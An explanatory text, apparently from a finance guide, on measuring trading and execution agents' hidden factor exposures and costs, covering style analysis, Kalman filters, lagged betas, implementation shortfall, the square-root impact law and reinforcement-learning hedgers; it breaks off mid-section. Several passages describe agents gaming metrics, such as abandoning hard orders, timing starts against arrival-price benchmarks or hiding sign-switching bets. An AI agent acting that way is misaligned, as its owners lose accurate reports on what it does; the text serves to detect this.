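Even very long records leave averages uncertain. The American stock market had a volatility of 20.4% over the 52 years that Merton studied, which gives its average return a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, even assuming the true average stayed constant throughout. No trading agent will run unchanged for even 16 years, so its owner has to decide whether to keep it without a good measurement of its skill, and its exposures are a much better basis for that decision.

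The standard error of 0.16 assumes that momentum has its usual volatility. If its volatility is half that for the month, the standard error doubles to 0.33. The standard error also grows when factors overlap. The variance inflation factor of 5 from the earlier example would raise it from 0.16 to 0.37, a factor of √5, and a month of data would no longer clearly separate momentum from the factors it overlaps with. Volatility also changes over time. Merton's estimates of the market's variance in successive four-year periods differ by a factor of more than 16. The simple formula assumes constant volatility, so an analyst should use standard errors that allow for changes in it.

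### Style analysis

With many factors and few observations, a regression can fit the data well and still misstate the portfolio's exposures. Sharpe's example is a Vanguard fund that invested in American shares and never sold short. He regressed its 60 monthly returns from 1985 to 1989 on twelve asset classes, such as value stocks, small stocks and several kinds of bonds. The regression explained 95.2% of the variance, but the estimated exposures included 110% in value stocks, −42% in medium-sized companies and −70% in intermediate government bonds.

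His remedy, known as style analysis, constrains the estimates using what the analyst already knows about the fund. Each exposure must lie between 0 and 100%, and together they must sum to 100%. A computer then searches within those limits for the mix of asset classes that minimises the variance of the difference between the fund's return and the mix's. For the Vanguard fund, it found about 70% value stocks and 30% small stocks. The explained variance fell only slightly, to 92.2%, and the estimates now matched the fund's policy. Requiring the exposures to sum to 100% while still allowing negative ones had hardly changed the estimates, so the better match came from ruling out short positions.

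The resulting mix also serves as a benchmark. To avoid hindsight, Sharpe estimated each fund's style from the previous 60 months and applied it to the next month's returns. The Vanguard fund trailed the S&P 500 by 0.20% a month but its own style by only 0.06%, so most of the shortfall came from the kinds of shares it bought. Fidelity's Magellan fund beat its style by 0.57% a month with a t-statistic of 3.76, after only four years. That was possible because its advantage was large compared with the monthly variation of 1.05% around it. (Magellan was also famous for having done well, and picking a fund for that reason inflates the t-statistic.)

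The limits help only if they hold for the portfolio being analyzed. De Roon, Nijman and ter Horst find them useful for constructing portfolios that mimic a fund without short positions. Half of our agent's positions are short. With Sharpe's limits, style analysis of its returns would assign close to 100% to Treasury bills, because a positive holding in any class of shares would add market risk that the agent doesn't have. All of the momentum profit would then appear as selection. Sharpe allows for other limits when a fund is known to sell short, but with daily returns and only a few factors, an ordinary regression is precise enough without them.

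### Exposures that move

Sharpe tracked changing exposures by repeating his analysis on a rolling window of the latest 60 months. For Magellan, this showed a gradual move from small companies towards large growth companies during the 1980s, as the fund grew to about $14 billion and it became harder to put enough money into small ones.

A longer window gives a less noisy estimate but takes longer to reveal a change in exposure. Suppose our agent's momentum exposure climbs steadily from 0 to 1.1 over a year. At the end of the year, a one-year window gives an estimate of about 0.55, the average exposure, with a standard error of 0.05. A 60-day window gives 0.97 with a standard error of 0.10, and a 21-day window gives 1.05 with a standard error of 0.16. All three estimates exceed the limit of 0.37, but the one-year estimate crosses it months later than the others. Neighbouring windows share nearly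 all of their data, so a smooth line on the chart is not evidence that the exposure is stable.

A Kalman filter replaces the window with a running estimate. It assumes that the true exposure takes a small random step each day, and it revises the estimate after each new return:

> new estimate = old estimate + gain × (actual return − old estimate × factor return)

> gain = P f ÷ (P f² + s²)

P is the variance of the old estimate, including the latest random step, f is the factor's return that day, and s is the daily specific volatility, here 0.19%. The bracketed term in the first line is the surprise. Suppose the old estimate is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.3, while the true exposure is 1.1. Momentum falls 0.5%, and the agent loses 0.55%. The old estimate implied a loss of only 0.1%, so the surprise is −0.45%, and the estimate rises to about 0.55. If momentum had fallen only 0.05%, the estimate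 would have risen by less than 0.01. A window counts both days equally until they drop out together, whereas the filter also tracks the uncertainty of its current estimate.

The analyst still has to choose the size of the daily step. With a typical step of 0.05, the standard error for our agent settles near 0.19. A step of 0.01 lowers it to about 0.09 but makes the estimate respond about five times more slowly. Analysts often choose the step size that makes the past surprises most probable. Designers who hold position records for the approved version can instead measure how much its exposure changed from day to day. The filter assumes gradual drift, so if a retrained policy moves the exposure from 0 to 1.1 overnight, even a filter with a step of 0.05 needs about ten trading days to register half the change.

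### Stale prices

A regression compares returns on the same day or month, so it understates an exposure when the portfolio's recorded prices lag behind the market. Suppose that only half of each true return enters the accounts at once, with 30% following in the next period and 20% in the one after:

> reported returnₜ = 0.5 rₜ + 0.3 rₜ₋₁ + 0.2 rₜ₋₂

A portfolio with a true market beta of 0.18 would then show a beta of 0.09, just inside our designers' band of ±0.10. Its reported volatility would be 62% of the true figure (√(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²)).

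Such lags arise without dishonesty. An index uses each share's last trade, which may have happened an hour before the close. Merton estimated that, from 1962 to 1978, about 73% of a day's true move appeared in the index on the same day and 22% on the next. Without a correction, his estimate of the market's variance would have been about 59% of the right value. Large American shares now trade right up to the close, but a similar lag appears when the owner of an agent that buys Japanese shares measures it against the American market. Tokyo closes before New York opens, so Japanese prices respond to an American fall the following day.

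The remedy is to include earlier market returns in the regression and add up their betas:

> rₜ = α + b₀ mₜ + b₁ mₜ₋₁ + b₂ mₜ₋₂ + eₜ, with total beta = b₀ + b₁ + b₂

Asness, Krail and Liew (2001), in *Do Hedge Funds Hedge?*, applied this and related techniques to monthly hedge fund returns from 1994 to 2000. They concluded that the simple estimates greatly understated the funds' market exposure, and that after the correction the broad index and most categories of fund had added no value. Cochrane repeated the exercise in a set of course notes, *Problem Set 8 answers*. Adding three monthly lags to the regression raised the hedge fund index's beta from 0.40 to 0.80 and lowered its alpha from 0.27% to −0.21% a month, though neither alpha was statistically significant. The lagged betas summed to 0.10 when the market rose and 0.69 when it fell, a pattern Cochrane describes as "slow recognition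 of losses".

Later evidence is more favorable to the funds. From October 2000 to the end of 2013, adding lags raised the beta only from 0.23 to 0.32, and alpha was 0.28% a month with a t-statistic of 3.35. The market earned so little over those years that the extra beta explained hardly any of the funds' profit. AQR also found a small but significant positive alpha for 1994 to 2014. It used annual returns, which are less affected by a lag of a month or two but left only about 20 independent observations. So the claim that hedge funds added nothing seems to apply only to the 1990s, but it is still necessary to check for lags.

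To check whether lags are a problem for a particular portfolio, an analyst can test whether one period's return predicts the next. In Cochrane's data, the correlation between successive monthly returns was 0.55 for convertible arbitrage funds, which hold bonds that trade infrequently, and 0.03 for managed futures funds, which trade liquid contracts. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge-Fund Returns*, considered several explanations for this pattern and found illiquid holdings the most likely. For an agent with a year of daily returns, a correlation above about 0.13 would be a reason to add lags. Adding them makes the estimate less precise, since a sum of four equally noisy betas has twice the standard error of one.

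### Option-like payoffs

Cochrane notes that a strategy's returns will also look correlated in a short sample if it earns steady gains and then suffers a huge loss. Such a strategy resembles selling put options, which pay their buyer when the market falls below a set level. Agarwal and Naik (2004), in *Risks and Portfolio Decisions Involving Hedge Funds*, found this pattern in a large number of equity-oriented hedge fund strategies. They warn that analyses based only on averages and variances ignore the accompanying risk of extreme losses.

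Suppose our agent sells the crash options from the earlier example every month, on $50 million of the index, and collects $100,000 each time. In a year without a crash, the options add $1.2 million of profit and too little market beta to breach the band. A regression on the market and momentum would attribute nearly all of that profit to alpha, at 1.2% a year. The agent's owner would see a larger alpha because the agent had taken on crash risk.

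Agarwal and Naik address this problem by adding factors that are option strategies, such as the return from buying a put on the index each month. A portfolio that sells puts will have a negative beta on that factor. A simpler version estimates one market beta for rising markets and another for falling ones. In Cochrane's notes, an index of funds described as equity market neutral had a beta of 0.07 in rising markets and 0.54 in falling ones.

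Neither remedy helps much when the record covers only calm markets. The monthly put factor returns −100% in every month without a crash, so the regression cannot separate a bet on this factor from alpha, which is also a constant. Cochrane's index covers 20 years from 1994, and he notes that the difference between the two betas did not appear in the data before 2008. The estimate therefore depends on very few bad months, and an unrelated event in one of them could have produced much of it. Daily returns help somewhat because the price of an unexpired option already responds more than proportionally to a moderate fall in the market. But if the agent's options expire within days or have strike prices far below the market, even daily returns may show almost no sign of the exposure.

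The option also needs to be chosen carefully. *Gamma Trading Skills in Hedge Funds* (2018) selects the option features that best replicate each fund's returns. After adjusting for these benchmarks and for Agarwal and Naik's factors, it found no evidence of selection skill in 30% of the replicated funds, from a sample of 10,958. This suggests that alphas measured without option factors can be misleading. However, an analyst who chooses the option after looking at the returns will sometimes find a good match by luck, so the match should also hold in months not used to choose it.

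### Exposures that switch sign

Suppose our agent has a momentum exposure of +1.1 on half of all days and −1.1 on the others, and the sign is unrelated to momentum's next return. Momentum still contributes 4.4% a year of volatility, and the agent's total volatility is still 5.3%. But the regression estimates the average exposure, which is zero. After a year of daily returns, the estimate would usually fall between −0.26 and +0.26, inside the limit of ±0.37. All 5.3% of volatility would appear as specific risk. Rolling windows and Kalman filters help if the agent keeps the same sign for months, but if it switches every few days, their estimates will also be close to zero.

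The sign cancels, but the size of the moves doesn't. On a day when momentum stands still, the agent's return has a standard deviation of 0.19%. When momentum moves half a percent in either direction, it is 0.58%. An analyst can therefore regress squared returns on squared factor returns:

> rₜ² = c + d fₜ² + remainder

For this agent d is 1.1², or 1.21. A constant exposure of 1.1 would give the same d, but it would also give a beta of 1.1 in the ordinary regression. The difference between d and the squared beta measures how much the exposure varies. If returns were normally distributed, the t-statistic for d would reach about 3.5 after 60 trading days. But in real markets, factors and individual shares all move more during turbulent periods, which makes d positive even for an agent with no momentum exposure. A large d therefore doesn't prove that an agent has momentum exposure, but it is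 a reason to ask for the holdings.

Timing regressions address a related case, in which the agent switches because it is predicting the factor. They add a term for the size of the factor's move:

> rₜ = α + b fₜ + c |fₜ| + eₜ

If the agent tends to be long momentum when the factor rises and short when it falls, it makes money from large moves in both directions, and c is positive. (A portfolio that sells options on the market has a negative c when f is the market's return.) If the agent picks the right sign on a fraction p of days, c is 1.1 × (2p − 1). At 75% accuracy, c is 0.55, and the regression would typically detect it in about six months. At 55% accuracy, c is 0.11, and detection would take about 15 years. Yet the agent would still earn about 5.6% a year from the switching. These earnings would appear as alpha in the ordinary regression, and designers who wanted a stock picker would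 mistake them for stock-picking skill.

The test has much more power if the analyst can guess what triggers the switch. For example, the agent might go long momentum after a week in which the factor rose and short after a week in which it fell. The analyst would then set sₜ₋₁ to +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, and replace the |fₜ| term with sₜ₋₁ × fₜ. If the guess is exactly right, the coefficient is 1.1 and its standard error after 21 days is 0.16, the same as for a constant exposure. If the guess matches the agent's sign on 75% of days, the coefficient falls to 0.55, which is still easy to detect within a few months. An analyst who tries 40 possible triggers should expect about two to look significant by chance, and should confirm any finding on later returns.

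None of this is necessary if the reviewer has daily holdings. Each evening's positions give an exposure of +1.1 or −1.1, both far outside the limit. The reviewer has to check the daily figures or their average absolute value, because a 20-day average of the signed exposure would be roughly zero and would not trigger a warning.

### Choosing between returns and holdings

An owner can calculate exposures from holdings at the end of the agent's first day, before there are any returns to analyse. Holdings also let the owner prevent a bet. Nitishinskaya and colleagues describe funds that calculate the exposures a portfolio would have after a proposed trade, and refuse the trade if those exposures fall outside set ranges. Methods based on returns cannot prevent a bet, because the gain or loss has to happen first.

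A risk model predicts a portfolio's behavior from its positions, but the portfolio sometimes behaves differently. Sharpe found that funds holding only utility companies' shares had returns more like those of a mixture of shares and bonds, because regulation made the companies' revenues slow to change. A model that classified each holding as a share would have missed the bond exposure. Returns also include the results of trades made between snapshots of the positions.

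An owner who has records of both holdings and returns should compare the exposures they imply. Suppose the nightly holdings imply an average momentum exposure of 0.1 over a year, while the regression on daily returns gives 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.05. Chance does not plausibly explain the gap. The agent may be making momentum trades during the day and closing them before the snapshot, or the risk model may be assigning the wrong exposures to some of its shares. To tell these apart, the owner can multiply each night's positions by the shares' actual returns on the next day and rerun the regression on that series. If the beta stays near 0.5, the risk model is assigning the wrong exposures. If it drops to 0.1, the missing exposure comes from trades made during the day, and the owner needs the record of fills.

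## Measuring execution cost and what it reveals about an agent's bets

To measure an agent's trading costs, an analyst compares its fills with a benchmark price. The ideal benchmark is the price that would have prevailed if the agent had not traded, but Leinweber (2002) points out in *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management* that nobody can observe it. The usual substitute is a paper portfolio, which makes the whole trade immediately, at the price when the decision was made and with no transaction costs. Implementation shortfall is the paper portfolio's profit minus the real portfolio's. Leinweber credits the comparison to Treynor in 1981 and the name to Perold (1988), in *The Implementation Shortfall*.

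The shortfall can be large. In Leinweber's example, the paper portfolio of the Value Line newsletter returned 26.2% a year from 1979 to 1991, while a real fund that made the same trades returned 16.1%. The fund waited to trade until subscribers had received the newsletter, so some of the gap probably came from buying shares after subscribers had pushed up their prices.

### One order in dollars

Suppose a client decides to buy 100,000 shares when the price is $50.00 and hands the order to an execution agent. The price is $50.05 when the agent starts trading. The agent buys 80,000 shares at an average of $50.20 and then stops, with the price at $50.60.

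> paper profit = 100,000 × ($50.60 − $50.00) = $60,000

> real profit = 80,000 × ($50.60 − $50.20) = $32,000

> shortfall = $28,000, or 56 basis points of the $5 million order

| Part of the shortfall | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before trading | 80,000 × $0.05 | $4,000 |
| Trading | 80,000 × $0.15 | $12,000 |
| Shares never bought | 20,000 × $0.60 | $12,000 |

Some analysts charge the delay to all 100,000 shares, which makes it $5,000 and reduces the last line to $11,000. The total doesn't change, but two agents' reports are comparable only if they use the same convention. The total excludes commissions. MathWorks' *Post-Trade Analysis Metrics Definitions*, which describes the formulas of Kissell Research Group, treats such costs as a separate fixed component.

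A report that covers only the fills leaves out the shares never bought, and an agent can exploit that. If an agent only offers to buy at 5 cents below the $50 market price, it might find that the price dips on half of all days, so the order fills and saves 10 basis points. On the other half, the price climbs 40 cents and the agent buys nothing, which costs the client 80 basis points. The average cost is 35 basis points, but the report shows a saving of 10.

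### Looking good on the wrong benchmark

Analysts compare fills with several benchmark prices. The arrival price is the market price when trading starts. The volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, is the average price of all the market's trades in the share over the period, with larger trades counting for more. If the VWAP in our example was $50.25, the same 80,000 fills produce these results:

| Benchmark | Price | Cost of the fills, in basis points |
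|---|---|---|
| Decision price | $50.00 | 40 |
| Arrival price | $50.05 | 30 |
| VWAP | $50.25 | −10 |
| Final price | $50.60 | −79 |

A negative cost is a gain, so the agent either lost 40 basis points or gained 79 on identical trades.

An agent can match the VWAP almost exactly by trading in step with the market's volume all day. If the price rises steadily by 2%, the client pays about 1% more than the decision price, and the agent reports a cost of zero. The agent's own trades also count toward the VWAP. If it accounts for 40% of the volume and pays 10 cents more than everyone else, the VWAP rises by 4 cents, and the agent appears to have overpaid by only 6 cents.

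The arrival price has a different weakness when the agent chooses its own starting time. The agent can wait while the price rises from $50.00 to $50.30, start trading there, and report no trading cost because the 30 cents count as delay. Measuring from the decision price includes those 30 cents, but the result then depends heavily on how the market happened to move.

A 2004 working paper by Gang Hu, *Measures of Implicit Trading Costs and Buy-Sell Asymmetry*, shows how heavily. Using institutional investors' orders, Hu measured cost from the previous day's close and split it into the price's move from that close to the VWAP and the cost relative to the VWAP. The price move alone explained 90.4% of the variation in cost, whereas the cost relative to the VWAP explained 5.7%. An analyst could therefore have predicted most of the cost without knowing what price the trader got. (The previous close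 usually comes before the decision, so the decision price would probably give a less extreme result.)

Hu concludes that the VWAP is the right benchmark for judging a trader, and that pre-trade prices are suited to measuring a strategy's cost. Judging by the VWAP is fair to a trader whose instructions fix the trading hours. But an agent that sets its own pace also chooses how much of the price move to be exposed to, so a reviewer who uses only the VWAP would miss most of the evidence of a bet.

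### Impact against price risk

Trading fast pushes the price against the agent, and trading slowly leaves it exposed to whatever the price does in the meantime. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, turned this into a calculation that became a standard starting point for execution algorithms. They divide the trading period into short intervals of length τ. In each one the price takes a random step. The agent's trades also shift the price permanently and, for that interval only, worsen the price it gets. If xₖ is the number of shares left to trade after interval k and σ is the share's volatility in dollars, then

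> variance of the shortfall = σ² × Σₖ τ xₖ²

The best schedule minimises the expected shortfall plus λ times this variance, where λ measures how much the trader dislikes risk. When both kinds of impact are proportional to trading speed, the solution for an order of X shares and a deadline T is

> shares left at time t = X × sinh(κ(T − t)) ÷ sinh(κT), with κ ≈ √(λσ² ÷ η)

Here sinh is the hyperbolic sine and η measures how strongly trading speed worsens the price. If λ is zero, the agent trades at a constant rate and has completed half the order halfway through the trading period. With κT = 2, it has completed 68% by that point.

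If a share has a daily volatility of 1.75%, an agent that buys at a constant rate over the whole day has a shortfall with a standard deviation of about 100 basis points (1.75% ÷ √3) from price moves alone. If temporary impact costs 10 basis points at that pace, finishing in a quarter of the day would halve the standard deviation to 50 basis points but quadruple the temporary impact to 40 basis points.

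Almgren and Chriss also compute a schedule with a negative λ. It postpones most of the trading, so it has more price risk than trading at a constant rate, and its expected cost is higher because the agent has to rush at the end. They remark that only a trader who likes risk would choose it. A reviewer can check for this pattern by measuring how much of each order an agent has completed halfway through the allotted time. If the average is 32%, the agent is either gambling or acting on a forecast.

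In this model price moves are unpredictable, so the best schedule is fixed at the start and does not change with the price. An agent that speeds up or slows down after a price move is therefore probably forecasting the next one. But it may simply mind losses more than it values equal gains. Almgren and Chriss cite colleagues at the broker ITG who showed that a trader with this preference should adjust to prices as the order proceeds.

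They also found that a trader could gain only a little by exploiting predictable price patterns, and that this gain didn't grow with the size of the order, whereas impact costs do. If someone claims that an agent saves a lot on large orders through timing, the savings more likely come from luck or a bet that hasn't gone wrong yet.

### The square-root law

To decide whether a cost is unusual, a reviewer needs to know what an order of that size normally costs. The best-supported rule is the square-root law:

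> impact = Y × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Y is a constant, roughly one. If the 80,000 shares in our example were 4% of the day's volume, and the share's volatility was 1.75%, the law predicts that the agent had pushed the price up by 35 basis points by the end of the order. Impact grows along the same curve during the order, so the predicted average cost is two-thirds of that, or 23 basis points above the arrival price. The agent paid 30 basis points above it, which is unremarkable by comparison.

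Sato and Kanazawa, in *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), studied all trading accounts in all liquid shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. The best-fitting exponent relating price impact to order size was one-half, within statistical error, both for individual shares and for individual traders. This is strong evidence that price impact grows with the square root of order size, at least in Tokyo.

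The constant Y is less certain. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law on 178 days of trading in Apple shares and found that a square root fitted far better than a straight line. Vasaikar had to guess which anonymous trades belonged to the same order, and fixed the power at one-half instead of estimating it. The estimate of Y was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. With the lower value, the expected cost of our order falls from 23 basis points to 8. A firm should therefore estimate Y from its own orders where it can.

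The square-root law also raises doubts about whether trading slowly reduces impact. In the Almgren-Chriss model, an order's temporary impact is inversely proportional to the time taken. But Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, write that two orders of the same size have essentially the same impact when one is traded at 0.1% of market volume and the other at 1%. All three work at Capital Fund Management, a hedge fund, and draw partly on its trading data. If they are right, an agent that takes ten times as long to trade an order takes on more price risk and reduces its impact very little.

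Yet when Leinweber analysed 13,651 share purchases that a large American pension fund made in 1991, patient trading did reduce costs. The two findings may be compatible. A patient buyer can wait for sellers to accept its price and so avoid paying the spread, a cost the square-root law doesn't cover. But waiting at the bid saves at most the spread compared with buying at the offer. If the spread is 4 basis points, designers can ask whether saving that much justifies another 50 basis points of price risk.

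Researchers still disagree about why the law holds. Price changes are nearly unpredictable, and *Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) assumes that this would be true both with and without a given trader's orders. If the orders are unrelated to where the price was already heading, the price changes they cause must also be uncorrelated over time. These changes then add up like a random walk, whose typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the orders do anticipate the price, the same reasoning gives impact proportional to volume.

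This would help detect bets, because an execution agent with roughly linear impact would probably be trading on a short-term forecast. But Bouchaud and colleagues object that a random walk's typical size is not its average, which is zero. The typical size could become the average only if the market recognised which anonymous trades belong to the same trader, which they consider implausible. On one reading, Bonart's argument also implies that an isolated order shouldn't follow the law. This seems to conflict with data from Bouchaud and colleagues' firm, although they intend to check it again. Until someone settles this, linear impact is at most a reason to investigate an agent further.

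### Unfilled shares as a position

A buyer who has 60% of an order left to buy is short those shares relative to the paper portfolio. If the price rises, the paper portfolio gains on them and the real one doesn't. The part of the shortfall that comes from price moves is therefore

> Σₜ side × (fraction unfilled before t) × (price change at t)

where side is +1 for a buy and −1 for a sell. Since every schedule carries some of this exposure, the reviewer can isolate the agent's own bet by subtracting the position that an approved schedule, such as a constant rate, would have had at the same moment. (The proposal to subtract the delta hedge from a learned hedge follows the same logic.) Say the approved schedule would have bought half of a $5 million order by midday and the agent has bought only 20%. It is then short $1.5 million relative to the plan. If the price rises 1% before it catches up,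 the bet costs $15,000, or 30 basis points of the whole order.

Adding up these gaps over many orders shows what the agent tends to bet on. The most common pattern is probably waiting for a price move to reverse. A reviewer can sort buy orders by whether the price rose or fell in the first hour, then compare how much the agent buys in the second. If it buys 30% of the order in the second hour after a fall but only 5% after a rise, it is betting that rises will reverse. Such a bet usually looks good, even if it gains nothing on average. For example, if waiting saves 20 basis points in four orders out of five and costs 80 in the fifth, the average gain is zero, but the median order and most monthly reports will show a saving.

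Fills alone can mislead, because an agent that leaves buy orders resting below the market price will buy more when the price falls, even if it has no forecast. The record of orders it placed, moved and cancelled is better evidence. If the agent lowers or cancels its bids after a rise, it is actively delaying its purchases.

### Buys, sells and market direction

When an agent's buys cost more than its sells, the difference may come entirely from the market's movement. Earlier studies repeatedly found that institutions pay more to buy than to sell, and some researchers attributed this to the information behind the orders. Hu offers a mechanical explanation instead. In a rising market, buys look expensive and sells look cheap when compared with any price from before the trade, and the pattern reverses when they are compared with a price from after the trade. Hu found both patterns in the data.

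A reviewer can allow for this with a regression across orders:

> shortfall = a + b × side × market return + remainder

If an agent trades a share with a market beta of one at a constant rate, b should be about 0.5, because on average half of the order is unfilled while the market moves. If the market rises 1%, buys will cost 50 basis points more than in a flat market and sells 50 less, even though the agent treats them alike. The slopes therefore reveal more about the agent's bets than the average costs do. If b is 0.8 for buys and 0.2 for sells, the agent buys late and sells early, which amounts to a bet that the market will fall.

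The slope can also differ between rising and falling markets. If an agent's buys have a b of 0.2 when the market rises and 0.8 when it falls, the agent tends to buy before rises and hold off during falls. This lowers the client's costs, but it also means the agent is predicting the market, which nobody asked it to do. The designers should find out about this before the predictions stop working.

The market return has to cover the same fixed window for every order, for example from the decision to the close. If the window ended whenever the agent finished, the agent would influence the number the reviewer uses to judge it.

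### Prices after each fill

Analysts call the price move after a fill the markout:

> markout = side × (price some minutes later − fill price) ÷ fill price

The agent's timing appears good if the price tends to rise after it buys. If the price tends to fall after its resting bids fill, better-informed traders are probably selling to it.

The agent's own price impact makes markouts harder to interpret. *The “double” square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025) used Tokyo data with trader identities to follow prices after individual trades. A trade's impact faded with the inverse square root of time, so it halved whenever the time since the trade quadrupled. If a purchase has raised the price by 4 basis points after one minute, impact alone should leave about 2 after four minutes and 1 after sixteen. A markout that grows from 4 to 6 to 9 over the same times suggests that the agent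 traded on a forecast. The reviewer should measure the markout after an order's last fill, because each further purchase pushes the price up again.

Maitrier and colleagues also built artificial orders by shuffling the traders' identities, and these had the same impact as real ones. They conclude that impact is essentially mechanical and has little to do with what the trader knows. A reviewer can therefore use other people's trades as a comparison group. If the agent's purchases have higher markouts than trades of similar size in the same share at a similar time of day, impact is unlikely to explain the excess.

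A price rise after the execution agent's purchases may reflect the client's forecast rather than the agent's. The client presumably bought the share because it expected the price to rise, and if the client is often right, prices will rise after the agent's purchases whenever it buys. The reviewer can compare the agent's actual fills with random times within the same order. Both include the client's forecast, so only the agent's timing can produce a consistent difference.

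### Baskets that fill one side first

When an agent trades many shares at once, the order in which they fill can create a factor exposure. Suppose our $100 million agent wants to buy $15 million of some shares and sell $15 million of others. If it buys in the morning and sells in the afternoon, it is long an extra $15 million of the market around midday, which gives it a beta of 0.15, above its limit of 0.10. This exposure does not appear in the nightly holdings. If the market moves about 1% on a typical day, the gain or loss from carrying the full imbalance for half a day has a standard deviation of about $105,000, or 35 basis points of the $30 million traded.

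An agent can end up betting on market direction without making a forecast. If it leaves resting orders on both sides and the market rises, buyers take its sell orders while its bids go unfilled, so it becomes short in a rising market. In a falling market it becomes long. It loses either way, much like a portfolio that sells options, even though its average market exposure is close to zero.

A reviewer can rebuild positions from the fills and run each half-finished basket through the risk model to check its exposure to momentum as well as to the market. If the shares to buy and the shares to sell are all recent winners, the finished trade adds no momentum exposure, but the half-finished one does. Almgren and Chriss extend their model to several securities and find that correlations between the securities strongly affect the best schedule. A sensible agent would therefore coordinate the buying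 and selling instead of trading each share separately.

### How many orders a comparison takes

Average costs are extremely noisy. If one order's shortfall has a standard deviation of 100 basis points, the difference between two algorithms' average costs has a standard error of

> SE = 100 × √(2 ÷ n)

where n is the number of orders each algorithm handles. For a true difference of 5 basis points to give a t-statistic of 2, the standard error has to be 2.5, which takes 3,200 orders each. At 20 orders a day per algorithm, that is 160 trading days. Even then, luck would leave the t-statistic below 2 about half the time. To detect the difference four times out of five, the firm would need about 6,300 orders each.

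These figures assume that the orders are independent, but a market rise increases the cost of every buy order placed that morning. Running both algorithms on the same days, with a similar mix of buys and sells, cancels much of this shared noise. Subtracting the market's effect over a fixed window also reduces the noise. With a market volatility of 1% a day and a slope of 0.5, the standard deviation falls from 100 basis points to 87, and the number of orders required falls from 3,200 to about 2,400.

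Estimating slopes takes far less data than estimating averages, as with betas. If one algorithm has a market slope of 0.5 and the other 0.8, about 70 orders each are enough to detect the difference with a t-statistic of 2, provided the orders fall on different days. A firm can establish within a few months that an agent is betting on the market, but it may need years to learn whether the agent's execution costs less.

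The comparison is fair only if both algorithms get similar orders, but traders tend to send urgent or difficult orders to the one they trust more. Suppose urgent orders cost 40 basis points and easy ones 10, whichever algorithm handles them. An algorithm that gets 70% urgent orders will average 31 basis points, and one that gets 30% will average 19. The same problem appears in Leinweber's data, where large trades mostly went to brokers with higher commissions and cost less than expected, while small "no-brainer" orders caused a disproportionate share of the costs. Nobody had assigned the orders at random, so we can't tell from the data how much of this was due to the brokers.

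Random assignment solves the problem. When an order arrives, a computer draws its algorithm by lot, ideally within groups of similar size, side and volatility, so that neither algorithm gets most of the large sells by chance. Some details decide whether the result is trustworthy:

- The analyst counts each order under the algorithm that the draw assigned, even if a trader later moved it to the other one. Otherwise the failures migrate.
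- Shares never bought count at their full cost, so that an agent can't improve its average by abandoning difficult orders.
- All orders in the same share on the same day go to the same algorithm, because one algorithm's impact would change the other's prices.
- The firm fixes the benchmark and the number of orders in advance. Someone who checks every week and stops at the first t-statistic of 2 will find differences that don't exist.

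A fixed schedule is a good benchmark for a learning agent because the schedule uses no forecasts. A difference between the two in slopes or in timing within the order shows what the agent has added.

### Bets that execution agents learn in training

An execution agent can learn its policy by executing many simulated orders and receiving a larger reward for a smaller shortfall. The policy it learns depends on how the simulator models impact. If the simulator only replays historical prices, the agent's trades have no impact, so it can reduce costs only by predicting prices or paying less of the spread.

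An agent trained in a simulator with the wrong impact model can learn to trade too slowly. Bouchaud and colleagues discuss a common type of model in which each trade moves the price by a fixed amount and the effect then fades. Versions in which impact grows with the square root of order size also make impact fall with the square root of the time taken to execute the order. In such a simulator, working an order ten times more slowly cuts its impact by a factor of about 3.2. They write that a difference of that size would be impossible to miss in real markets, and it isn't there. In live trading, the agent would therefore accept a great deal of price risk without getting the saving it was trained to expect.

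If Bonart's theory is correct, other traders adapt to each participant's pattern of orders, so no single impact model can be right for every strategy. Retraining an agent would then change its pattern of orders and, after a while, its impact, so costs measured on the old version might not apply to the new one.

An agent can also learn to bet on the direction of prices from its training data. If shares rose by 10% a year in the data, they rose by about 4 basis points a day. That is tiny compared with the noise in one order, but over millions of simulated orders it is enough to teach an agent to buy early and sell late. Designers can test for this before live trading by turning a set of price paths upside down, so that every rise becomes an equal fall, and swapping buy and sell orders. An agent that isn't betting on direction would trade the mirrored orders at the same pace as the originals.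 If its buys are consistently faster than the matching sells, it has learned to bet on rising prices.

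## Experiments with reinforcement-learning hedgers and market makers

Hedging and market-making agents are easier to study than stock-picking agents because researchers know in advance roughly what the agent should hold. A hedger should hold about as many shares as the textbook formula gives, and a market maker should hold close to none. Researchers can subtract that amount from the agent's position and study the rest as a separate trading strategy. Finding an unwanted bet in a stock-picking agent instead requires a risk model, and people can disagree about which factors belong in it. Researchers can also run the same hedger or market maker through 100,000 simulated versions of the same three months, so luck hardly affects the averages.

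Each agent in these experiments learned by reinforcement learning. It traded in a simulated market, received a numerical reward after each step or at the end, and adjusted its policy to raise its average reward. Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2024 and used small networks or simpler methods, so their technology is dated, but they are still the clearest evidence of how an objective can lead an agent to make a bet.

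### Subtracting the standard hedge

Suppose a bank sells a call option for $3.16. The option lets its buyer purchase a share, now worth $100, for $100 in 63 trading days, so if the share ends at $110, the bank owes $10. To delta hedge, the bank starts by holding a little over half a share, then buys towards one share if the price rises and sells towards none if it falls.

Deep hedging replaces the formula with a neural network that chooses the number of shares each day. Training minimises some measure of the hedging error:

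> hedging error = payment owed on the option − final value of the hedge portfolio

A positive error is a loss. A common measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

> CVaR at level α = average hedging error over the worst (1 − α) of outcomes

CVaR at the 95% level averages the worst 5% of outcomes. At 50% it averages the worst half, and at 1% it averages nearly all outcomes.

*Is the difference between deep hedging and delta hedging a statistical arbitrage?* (2024), by François and colleagues, tests Horikawa and Nakagawa's claim that in an idealised market, where traders can replicate any payoff exactly, a learned hedge can equal the delta hedge plus a profitable bet. François and colleagues used a more realistic simulator, fitted to the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020, in which volatility changes daily and rises most after price falls. The simulated share gained an average of 0.06% a day, or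 about 15% a year. The researchers trained an agent at each of eight CVaR levels on 400,000 simulated price paths and tested it on 100,000 new ones. The agents paid no trading costs and could each borrow up to $100.

They then subtracted one hedge from the other:

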